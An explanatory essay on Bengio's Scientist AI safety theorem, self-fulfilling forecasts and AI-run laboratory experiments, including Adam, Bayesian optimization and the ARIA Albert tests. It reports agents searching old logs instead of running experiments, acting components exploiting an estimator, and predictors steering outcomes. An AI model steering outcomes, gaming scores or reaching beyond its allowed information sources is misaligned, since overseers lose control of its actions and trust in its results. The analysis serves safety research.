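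The formal version of the requirement rules out favoring one future over another that the prior treats as equivalent. Here, left and right are mirror images, so a consequence-invariant Predictor that announces 3/4 at position −3 must announce 1/4 at position 3, and at position 0 it must announce 1/2. It can't steer toward 5, which would require announcing more than 1/2 at position 0. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer toward 0, which is its own mirror image. They impose this symmetry on the training process rather than on each Predictor it produces, since a partly trained Predictor will almost always make some lopsided errors.

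The experiment generator could not meet the informal requirement, because its training rewards it for a predicted effect of its proposals, the information people would gain. The 2026 paper applies the requirement only to the Predictor. It leaves action to a scaffold, ordinary code that calls the Predictor and other tools according to explicit rules. Any learned component that chooses which tools to call should be rewarded for better predictions rather than for effects in the world. Information gain about theories roughly meets that criterion, but it still gives the generator a goal.

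### What the safety bound covers

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind the harm check, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering. (Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harm.) Their main theorem is

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor})\;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

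Both factors are defined by sorting all possible Predictors into bands with similar training error. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training starts. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training raises that share at most a thousandfold, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. The bound holds at every step of training, so it also covers Predictors that are still far from accurate.

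The theorem follows almost immediately from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either factor directly in practice. Researchers can refute the claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find any doesn't prove it.

Their case for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot whose harm check would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users before a disaster happened. If 1% of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and it depends heavily on the errors being independent. If one Predictor in 1,000 had a single blind spot that caused all the errors, the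 share would be at least 1 in 1,000. They accept in an appendix that the argument weakens if harmful errors line up with common patterns of error.

The most serious gap for the research cycle is that the theorem doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. A single missed hazard can result in a dangerous experiment on a virus. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the data contain enough evidence to recognize the hazard, and evidence is likely to be thinnest for the novel experiments that could provide the most information. A cautious check can block an experiment if some of the system's theories predict harm, but it can't take into account a theory that the system has never considered.

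Small risks from separately approved answers can also add up. If 100 answers each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.05, and the increases add, the odds of the harm rise by a factor of about 148. Bengio and colleagues therefore require a separate limit for the whole series of answers, and this limit would have to be established for each deployment. A quantilizer that draws one step at a time has a similar problem with experiments that are harmless alone but dangerous together.

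The theorem also does not cover agentic scaffolds, misuse, interactions between several Predictors, or data collection that someone has engineered so that even honest beliefs lead to harm. Bengio and colleagues think such data collection would be hard to arrange on purpose and very unlikely to arise by accident. In the research cycle, however, the system's own proposals influence what data people collect.

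### Forecasts that make themselves true

The number line is an artificial case of a common problem. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. If the system announces 10%, support falls away and 10% turns out to be right. Announcing 90% would also turn out to be right, as would 80%, though only precariously. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine which answer to give, even though the choice affects whether the company succeeds.

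Under the 2025 proposal, people would ask what would happen if the answer had no effect on the world. Heitzig objects that the founder will read the answer, so the answer would describe a world she isn't in. In the 2026 design, the Predictor treats the release of its answer as an intervention and estimates what would follow from each possible announcement. The scaffold then chooses among the self-consistent answers using a rule that people can audit, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted harm.

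Heitzig would remove this choice by having the system report a set of probabilities. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on the whole set or any part of it, and the system reports the smallest such set. To find it, the system starts with the probability that would result if it gave no answer, adds the one that would result if it announced that probability, and continues until nothing new appears.

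In Heitzig's worked example, the startup has a 40% chance of success if the system gives no answer. Announcing 40% would lower the chance to about 31%, and further rounds would lower it toward 10%. The final set runs from 10% to about 26%, with a few scattered values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90% because a search that starts at 40% never reaches them. A variant that must include all three self-fulfilling answers (10%, 80% and 90%) gives a range from 10% to 90%, which is even-handed but too wide to be of much use to the founder. Someone still has to choose between these rules, but they can do so before anyone asks a question.

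Researchers running an experiment can often avoid Heitzig's objection more simply, by sealing the forecast until the trial is over so that nobody acts on it. But they can't seal the proposal, because they have to read it to run the experiment.

### When the results come back

The dataset is fixed during each training run, but Bengio and colleagues allow later observations, including the effects of the Predictor's own answers, to be added for the next run. An experiment proposed after one run can therefore shape the Predictor trained in the next. They argue that the current Predictor still has no incentive to influence future data, because no training signal rewards it for doing so.

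The choice of experiments also can't push honest beliefs in a planned direction, because the system's possible later beliefs, weighted by their probability, must average to its current ones. The generator learns only from the system's simulations, so it has no information the system lacks that would let it pick experiments favorable to one theory. This protection weakens if the simulations are wrong, or if people record only the results they like.

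The developers' choices could still reintroduce a motive to shape the data. Suppose they test two Predictors, each in a separate clinic where patients follow a treatment more carefully if they expect it to work. One Predictor announces a 90% success rate and the other 50%, and both forecasts come true. On the new records, the first has an average error of 0.47 bits per patient and the second has 1 bit. If the developers keep the one with the smaller error, they reward it for making its clinic more predictable.

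Consequence-invariant training forbids selecting Predictors in this way during a run. But a research group also chooses between runs which designs to develop further, and the rule doesn't cover those choices. Over many generations, they could favor designs that steer, even if no Predictor was ever rewarded for steering. The group could avoid this by comparing all its designs on the same records, gathered where none of the designs had any influence.

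### Keeping beliefs separate from actions

Abram Demski's forum post *The Credit Assignment Problem* gives a reason to build the part of a system that predicts separately from the part that acts. The observed outcome shows which way to adjust a wrong forecast, but it doesn't show how to adjust an action, because the agent never finds out what would have happened if it had acted differently. Demski argues that learning to act therefore depends on learning to predict. For example, a system can learn to estimate how good its prospects are, then judge each action by whether the estimate rises or falls.

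With that arrangement, the acting part could score well by corrupting the estimates, so the predicting part seems to need protection. A predictor that knows what the acting part is planning can allow for it, but only if the predictor's hardware and inputs remain intact. An agent might want to preserve this protection, since accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal. But an agent scored directly on the estimates has less reason to keep them accurate.

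In Scientist AI, the generator is the acting part. It proposes experiments, and the estimator scores them. The generator can't rewrite the estimator, but if it searches hard enough for high scores, it will tend to find designs that the estimator overrates. Sampling at a moderate temperature limits this. The 2026 design also protects the Predictor by blocking any training signal that would reach it through its released answers. However, the acting part can legitimately influence the predicting part through experiments, and blocking those would leave the system with nothing new to learn from.

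### Would an agent learn faster?

People may abandon a safer system if an agent gives them better results. Gwern (2016), in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that a tool AI, which only answers questions, will lose to an agent that acts, partly because the agent can choose its own data. A medical trial that reviews its results along the way can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed trial would need. An adaptive bandit learner is better at identifying the best arm than one that follows a fixed schedule. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should never do worse than a tool.

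Choosing each test based on earlier results can take far fewer tests than fixing the plan in advance. Suppose a researcher wants the lowest effective dose out of 1,024 possible doses, and each test gives a clear answer. If each result determines the next test, the researcher can halve the range each time and find the dose in 10 tests. With a plan fixed in advance, the researcher needs 1,023 tests to be sure of finding it.

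This objection is strong against a system that only studies the data it receives, but Scientist AI also chooses experiments. People have to run them, which takes time. Gwern points out that if a human accounts for half the delay in a trading system, speeding up the rest can never make it more than twice as fast. A day spent on approval matters much less in a month-long drug trial, but it would matter more in a laboratory where machines finish each test in minutes.

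To find the dose in 10 tests, the system has to take in each result before it proposes the next test. Retraining the Predictor 10 times would be slow, but the scaffold could add each result to the next question instead. Bengio and colleagues permit this as long as the result serves only as information for the current question and doesn't train the Predictor to steer the world. In 2025, they described feeding the system's outputs and new observations back into its next question as a way to turn Scientist AI into an agent, which they wanted to avoid. In the later paper, they accept that the whole system may be an agent and rely on explicit, audited code to control it. Scientist AI therefore needs the scaffold to experiment quickly, and the safety theorem doesn't cover the scaffold.

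## AI systems that choose laboratory experiments

Scientist AI would propose experiments for people to run, but some laboratories already let a machine choose and run its own experiments. People decide what the machine may vary and how much it may spend. Within those limits, it looks for the best experiment it can find, and no rule makes it settle for one that is good enough.

### A robot that counted the cost

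An early example is Adam, a "robot scientist" built at Aberystwyth University in Wales, whose main results appeared in 2009. Adam looked for the genes that code for certain yeast enzymes. Biologists believed these enzymes existed but hadn't matched them to any gene. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* (Sverchkov and Craven, 2017) explains that designing one of Adam's experiments meant choosing which gene to delete and which nutrients to add. If yeast without the gene grows poorly, and adding the enzyme's product restores its growth, the gene probably codes for that enzyme.

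Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes the experiments available to the robot in an earlier test of the method. The robot had eight yeast strains, each missing one gene, and nine nutrients that it could add singly or in pairs. That allowed 45 combinations per strain, or 360 experiments in total. The nutrients' relative costs ranged from 10 to 9,375.

The system tried to minimize the total cost of narrowing its hypotheses down to one. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible sequence of experiments, so the system used an estimate. It multiplied the average cost of the other experiments by the number it would probably still need after the next one, then added the cost of the next one.

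Suppose four hypotheses are equally likely and other experiments cost 100 on average. An experiment costing 30 would separate one hypothesis from the other three. Three times in four it would leave three hypotheses, which could take two more experiments to resolve, so the estimated total is 30 + 100 × 1.5 = 180. An experiment costing 53 would split the hypotheses evenly and leave one more experiment to do, for a total of 153. The system would therefore choose the experiment costing 53, but it would reject an equally informative one costing 9,375.

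*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King, Whelan and colleagues, 2004) reports that this strategy cost a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The formula counts the price of materials but no other effects, which was reasonable for yeast growing in small plastic wells.

Adam then tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found good evidence for 12. But *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes a doubtful conclusion. After tests with 11 nutrients, Adam identified a gene as the source of the enzyme glutaminase. The gene also helps regulate metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast left out this kind of regulation, so it had no basis for choosing an experiment that would test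 the other explanation.

### Bayesian optimization

In a self-driving laboratory, robots make and measure samples while a program chooses what to try next. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such laboratories for materials like gels and polymer blends. When each experiment is a single recipe, the program usually chooses the next one by Bayesian optimization.

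The program fits a statistical model to the results so far. The model predicts a result for every untested recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A formula called an acquisition function combines the prediction and its uncertainty into a score. The laboratory tests the recipe with the highest score, adds the result to the data and repeats the process.

One common acquisition function is the expected improvement over the best result so far. If y(x) is the unknown result of recipe x, then

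$$\mathrm{EI}(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;y(x)-y_{\text{best}})\big]$$

Suppose the strongest gel so far has a strength of 10. Recipe A will almost certainly give 10.5, for an expected improvement of 0.5. Recipe B is equally likely to give 5 or 13. Its average is only 9, but its expected improvement is 1.5 because the laboratory can keep the old gel if the new one is weaker, so the program tries B.

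If the laboratory will use only recipes it has tested, expected improvement is the value of information for a single trial. It scores experiments by how much they are expected to increase the gel's strength over the best result so far, whether or not they explain why the gel is strong. Choosing experiments this way can save a lot of work. The review *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* describes a system that optimized a test of enzyme activity after trying only 7% of the possible combinations of settings.

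People can protect the laboratory by removing settings from the search, so that the program can't choose them however high they would score. Chen and colleagues mention excluding liquids too thick for a robot to pipette, conditions outside an instrument's operating range, and compositions that safety rules prohibit.

Often nobody knows in advance which recipes will fail, so the program has to learn this from failed runs. A common method multiplies each recipe's expected improvement by its estimated chance of working. If recipe B has a 70% chance of clogging the equipment, its score falls from 1.5 to 0.45, and the program chooses recipe A instead.

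That is sensible for clogs but not for explosions, because a large enough expected improvement can outweigh any risk. If B's expected improvement were 15, its score would be 4.5 and the program would choose it despite the 70% chance of failure. For serious hazards, designers need a separate limit on the probability of breaking a constraint. Learning from failures also works only if the laboratory can recover from them. Even then, instruments drift and chemicals age, so a recipe that was safe last month may no longer be safe.

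### Testing where explanations disagree

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for finding scientific laws, such as the law governing a gel's strength, which is a different task from finding a strong gel. A small language model suggests many possible mechanisms, and a larger one turns them into a main hypothesis, some alternatives and a range of settings worth testing. The system then looks for the experiment for which these hypotheses predict the most different results.

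Consider two rate laws for an enzyme, where S is the concentration of the substance it acts on. In the second law, too much of the substance slows the reaction:

$$v=\frac{10\,S}{1+S}\qquad\text{or}\qquad v=\frac{10\,S}{1+S+S^2/10}$$

At S = 0.5, the predicted rates are 3.33 and 3.28, too close to distinguish with a slightly noisy measurement. At S = 20, they are 9.5 and 3.3, so one experiment at the high concentration is more informative than many at the low one.

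After each result, the system refits the candidate laws to the data. It also fits them to random resamples of the data to check whether the leading law depends on a few points that favor it by chance. If it does not, the system switches to experiments that measure the law's constants more precisely.

The experiment on which predictions differ most may not be the one that yields the most information. Suppose four equally likely hypotheses predict results of 1, 1, 1 and 9 for one experiment, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 for another. The first has the largest gap between predictions, but with exact measurements it yields only 0.81 bits, while the second yields 2. If measurements can be off by 2, the first experiment still separates the hypothesis that predicts 9 from the rest, while the second may barely distinguish the hypotheses. Sverchkov and Craven describe a comparison on models of human cell signaling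 in which choosing the experiment with the largest gap worked better than choosing the one with the highest entropy.

Kabra and colleagues also built a set of simulated tasks, ActiveSciBench. In the 57 enzyme tasks, the system can set seven quantities, including temperature, acidity and several concentrations. It has to discover which of them matter and find the formula for the reaction rate. In the 45 gene-regulation tasks, the system can raise or lower the activity of chosen genes and observe the others. It has to work out which genes activate or repress which others. The researchers also used NewtonBench, an existing set of tasks based on altered laws of physics.

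The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each method recovered the correct form of the law or the entire gene network. A dash means Kabra and colleagues report no result.

| Method | Physics laws | Enzyme laws | Gene networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AutoSciLab | 67.6 | 35.1 | 31.1 |
| Bayesian experimental design | 11.1 | 31.6 | – |
| Bayesian optimization | 24.5 | 5.3 | – |
| Formula fitting on fixed data (PySR) | 24.1 | 7.9 | – |
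| Language model alone | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model that can write code | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Network fitting on fixed data (GIES) | – | – | 6.7 |
| Testing where uncertainty is highest | – | – | 4.4 |

Bayesian optimization predicted the physics results almost exactly in 68.5% of tasks but found the right law in only 24.5%. A formula can fit well and still have the wrong form. When the researchers removed the rule for choosing experiments by disagreement, LLM-AutoSciLab's performance dropped substantially on all three sets. The rest of the system stayed the same, so this is the best evidence that its choice of experiments matters. The researchers estimate that the strongest competing methods need two to five times as many experiments to match LLM-AutoSciLab.

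LLM-AutoSciLab has a clear lead on gene networks, where it solved 14 of 45 tasks and the next best method solved 3. Its lead on enzymes is much less certain because the reported percentages match 57 tasks for LLM-AutoSciLab but only 38 for most of the other methods, apparently including just three hard ones. On the easy and medium tasks, Bayesian experimental design seems to have solved 12 of 35 and LLM-AutoSciLab 11 of 36. The overall lead then comes from the hard tasks, where LLM-AutoSciLab solved 9 of 21 and Bayesian experimental design solved none of its 3. A method that solves 43% of hard tasks would still fail three in a row about 19% of the time.

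The main language model in these tests was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so its scores of zero without the system are poor evidence about current models. But a stronger model might not help the system as much as expected. With the newer Qwen3-32B as its main model, LLM-AutoSciLab found fewer correct laws and networks on all three sets than with GPT-4o-mini. The tests were also simulations that left out failed experiments and differences in cost. Even moderate noise sharply reduced the number of gene networks that the system recovered completely.

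### Interventions on paper

*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, May 2026) also reports large gains from intervening, but its interventions are only questions to a language model. The study used a test that lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, then asks whether a causal claim follows.

They argue that more of the usual training can't solve this problem. Their theorem applies to models that must give similar scores to similar inputs. In a long description of 24 variables, only a few words may separate a true claim from a false one, so the two get almost the same score. The theorem assumes that training barely changes how the model represents its inputs, which may not hold for large modern models.

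In their alternative, the language model first proposes several causal graphs, which are diagrams of what affects what. A separate program then picks the yes-or-no question with the highest information gain, such as whether C would change if someone set A. The model answers the question three times, and the program uses the majority answer to update the probability of each graph by Bayes' rule. The assumed error rate is 10%, so each update multiplies the odds of a graph that predicted the answer over one that didn't by nine.

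GLM-5.1 scored 34.2 out of 100 when asked directly and 93.2 with this procedure. The score, F1, penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. LLaMA-7B, a much weaker model, rose from 26.8 to 72.6. Training it on about 206,000 examples had brought it to 92.0.

Roy and Parbhoo argue that the model's answers, if reliable, have the same logical content as physical experiments. But a model can't be reliable about something its evidence doesn't settle. In the earlier drug example, asking the model what would happen if everyone took the drug would add nothing to the hospital's records. The test doesn't require new evidence. A claim counts as correct only if it holds in every causal graph that fits the data, so a perfect reasoner could answer from the text alone. The gains show that a model can reason better about existing data when a program breaks the problem into small questions and combines the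 answers.

In a larger test, with up to 24 variables, the correct answer to every question is no, so a program that always answered no would score 100%. The procedure's advantage over trained models seems even greater on this test. It scored 83% or 86%, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses, compared with 52% for a model trained on 1.3 million examples.

### Albert and the invented worlds

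In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026), of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), let newer models run experiments whose results the models couldn't work out in advance. The researchers built five simulated worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each had about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth, so remembering a textbook wouldn't help.

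The AI system Albert gives a language model several roles. An Explorer makes the first observations, a Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments to test them, and a Director picks an experiment. A Technician runs it with the world's three to six instruments. When the records grow too long, a Chronicler summarizes them. The cycle continues until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed.

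GPT-5.5 found all five rules in chemistry and all but one in the causal world. Gemini 3.5 Flash found every causal rule but only two in chemistry. In ecology, physics and genetics, neither model found more than three. Scores rose markedly among models released over the previous six months, and newer models now lead, so these figures probably understate what current systems can do.

The scoring is generous, however. Rowstron and Chadha took the best of three runs in each world and didn't penalize false rules. If a model found every rule in only a third of its runs, its best of three would be perfect about 70% of the time. A model that found three rules and also proposed two false ones would score the same as a model that proposed only the three correct rules.

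In early runs, some agents looked for logs from previous attempts instead of relying on new experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, since old logs are useful evidence, but they isolated each run and restricted its memory in response. The episode shows that a fixed set of instruments limits an agent only if the agent has no other way to get information. Reading a log was harmless here, but an agent with the same habit and wider access could do damage while searching for answers.

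### Writing the protocol

An agent may choose a single setting, such as a temperature from an approved range, or it may write a protocol, deciding what to mix, when to heat it and what to do if it turns cloudy. Chen and colleagues explain that writing a protocol involves a sequence of decisions rather than a single choice, and that an early step may have delayed or irreversible effects.

The number of possible protocols also grows quickly with the number of steps. Four choices at each of 32 steps give 4³², or about 18 billion billion, protocols. People can approve each step but not every sequence of steps, as in the bandit researchers' grid world.

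A safety check on only the final mixture can miss dangers in the order of the steps, so the check has to cover the procedure too. For example, pouring concentrated sulfuric acid slowly into water is standard practice, but pouring water into the acid can make it boil and spatter, even though both protocols use the same ingredients and end with the same mixture.

According to Chen and colleagues, practical systems usually keep protocols structured. An agent might be able to set the temperatures and times in a fixed template but not add a step. If a language model writes the plan, Chen and colleagues recommend that separate programs check it against the constraints and carry it out, and that the laboratory record what was checked. This makes the plan easier to audit, but the programs can check only for hazards that someone has described or that a model can predict.

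ARIA's second test shows how agents' behavior can change when they write their own procedures. Agents had to find the best blend of 40 ingredients using noisy measurements, and each experiment after the first 15 reduced the score. Some agents could only choose blends and measure them, while others could also write programs to analyze results and plan the search.

When allowed to write code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. Gemini models often wrote programs that fitted several statistical models and scored huge numbers of possible blends, and many of these programs exceeded time or memory limits. Across 50 runs per setup, the ability to write code did surprisingly little by itself to improve the overall score.

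The designers had set the same penalty for writing and running a program as for one experiment, whatever the program's size. The penalty on each of the pink-car agent's checks had the same weakness. The sandbox's limits on time and memory capped the excessive use. A laboratory would need similar limits on everything a protocol can use up.

### What the scores count

The simulations are good evidence that aggressive selection can reduce the number of experiments needed when the actions are few and harmless. *PHYSGYM* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) defines an experiment in its 97 physics tasks as a choice of values for listed variables, within a fixed quota. ActiveSciBench works much the same way. A simulated experiment only returns numbers, so even the most extreme choice can't hurt anyone.

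For the same reason, these scores can't show how an agent would behave if it could design any experiment. A discovery benchmark gives the same score to an agent that finds a rate law with a few drops of liquid and to one that finds it in the same number of experiments but uses up the building's entire supply of a chemical. A newer model's higher score is therefore evidence that it has become better at inquiry, but doesn't show that it experiments more safely.

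In their survey of self-driving laboratories, Chen and colleagues propose that benchmarks also measure costs and violations of constraints. Such a benchmark would detect the second agent's behavior if someone had set a limit on the chemical. To detect side effects that nobody had listed, a benchmark would have to simulate more of the laboratory, including shared supplies and other people's samples, and compare the laboratory's condition before and after each experiment.
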